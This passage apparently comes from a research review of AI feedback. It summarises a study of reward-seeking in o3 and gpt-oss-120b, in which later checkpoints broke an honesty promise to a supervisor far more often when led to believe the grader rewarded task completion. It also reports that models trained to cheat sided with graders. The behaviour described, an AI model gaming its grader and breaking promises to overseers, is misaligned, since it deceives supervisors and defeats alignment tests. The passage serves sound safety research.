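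The policy exploited the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it assessed one at a time. Pairwise comparison is the usual format for AI preference labels, so it would be useful to know whether the same happens in dialogue. The debate experiments covered only mathematics, where a critic can point to a definite mistake. On a question of tone or judgement, a critic could make a convincing case against almost any answer, and the researchers leave such tasks to future work.

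### Models that side with the grader

All these remedies assume that the policy picks up habits that a particular judge happens to reward. A capable model might instead learn to work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this on checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

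A model that follows its grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI fine-tuned one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and another copy on documents stating the reverse. They used training documents because a model given these claims in a prompt may recognise that it is being tested and answer accordingly.

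In one coding task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader said to reward finishing | Grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the supposed grader's wishes grew from 16 points to 78. The model also sided with the grader more as training went on when averaged over 14 coding tests of neutral choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. Its choices between users and developers changed much less, so it had not just become more responsive to the documents in general. In a separate experiment, versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests shifted by an average of 86 points towards the grader's wishes, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

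The trend was stronger in some tests than in others, and the documents mostly described automatic graders for coding rather than AI judges of conversation. The results do not show that AI feedback produces this tendency. If it did, a better judge would improve the policy's behavior when the policy expects that judge to grade it. Højmark and colleagues warn that, in that case, developers could not use ordinary alignment tests to distinguish such a model from one that shares their aims.
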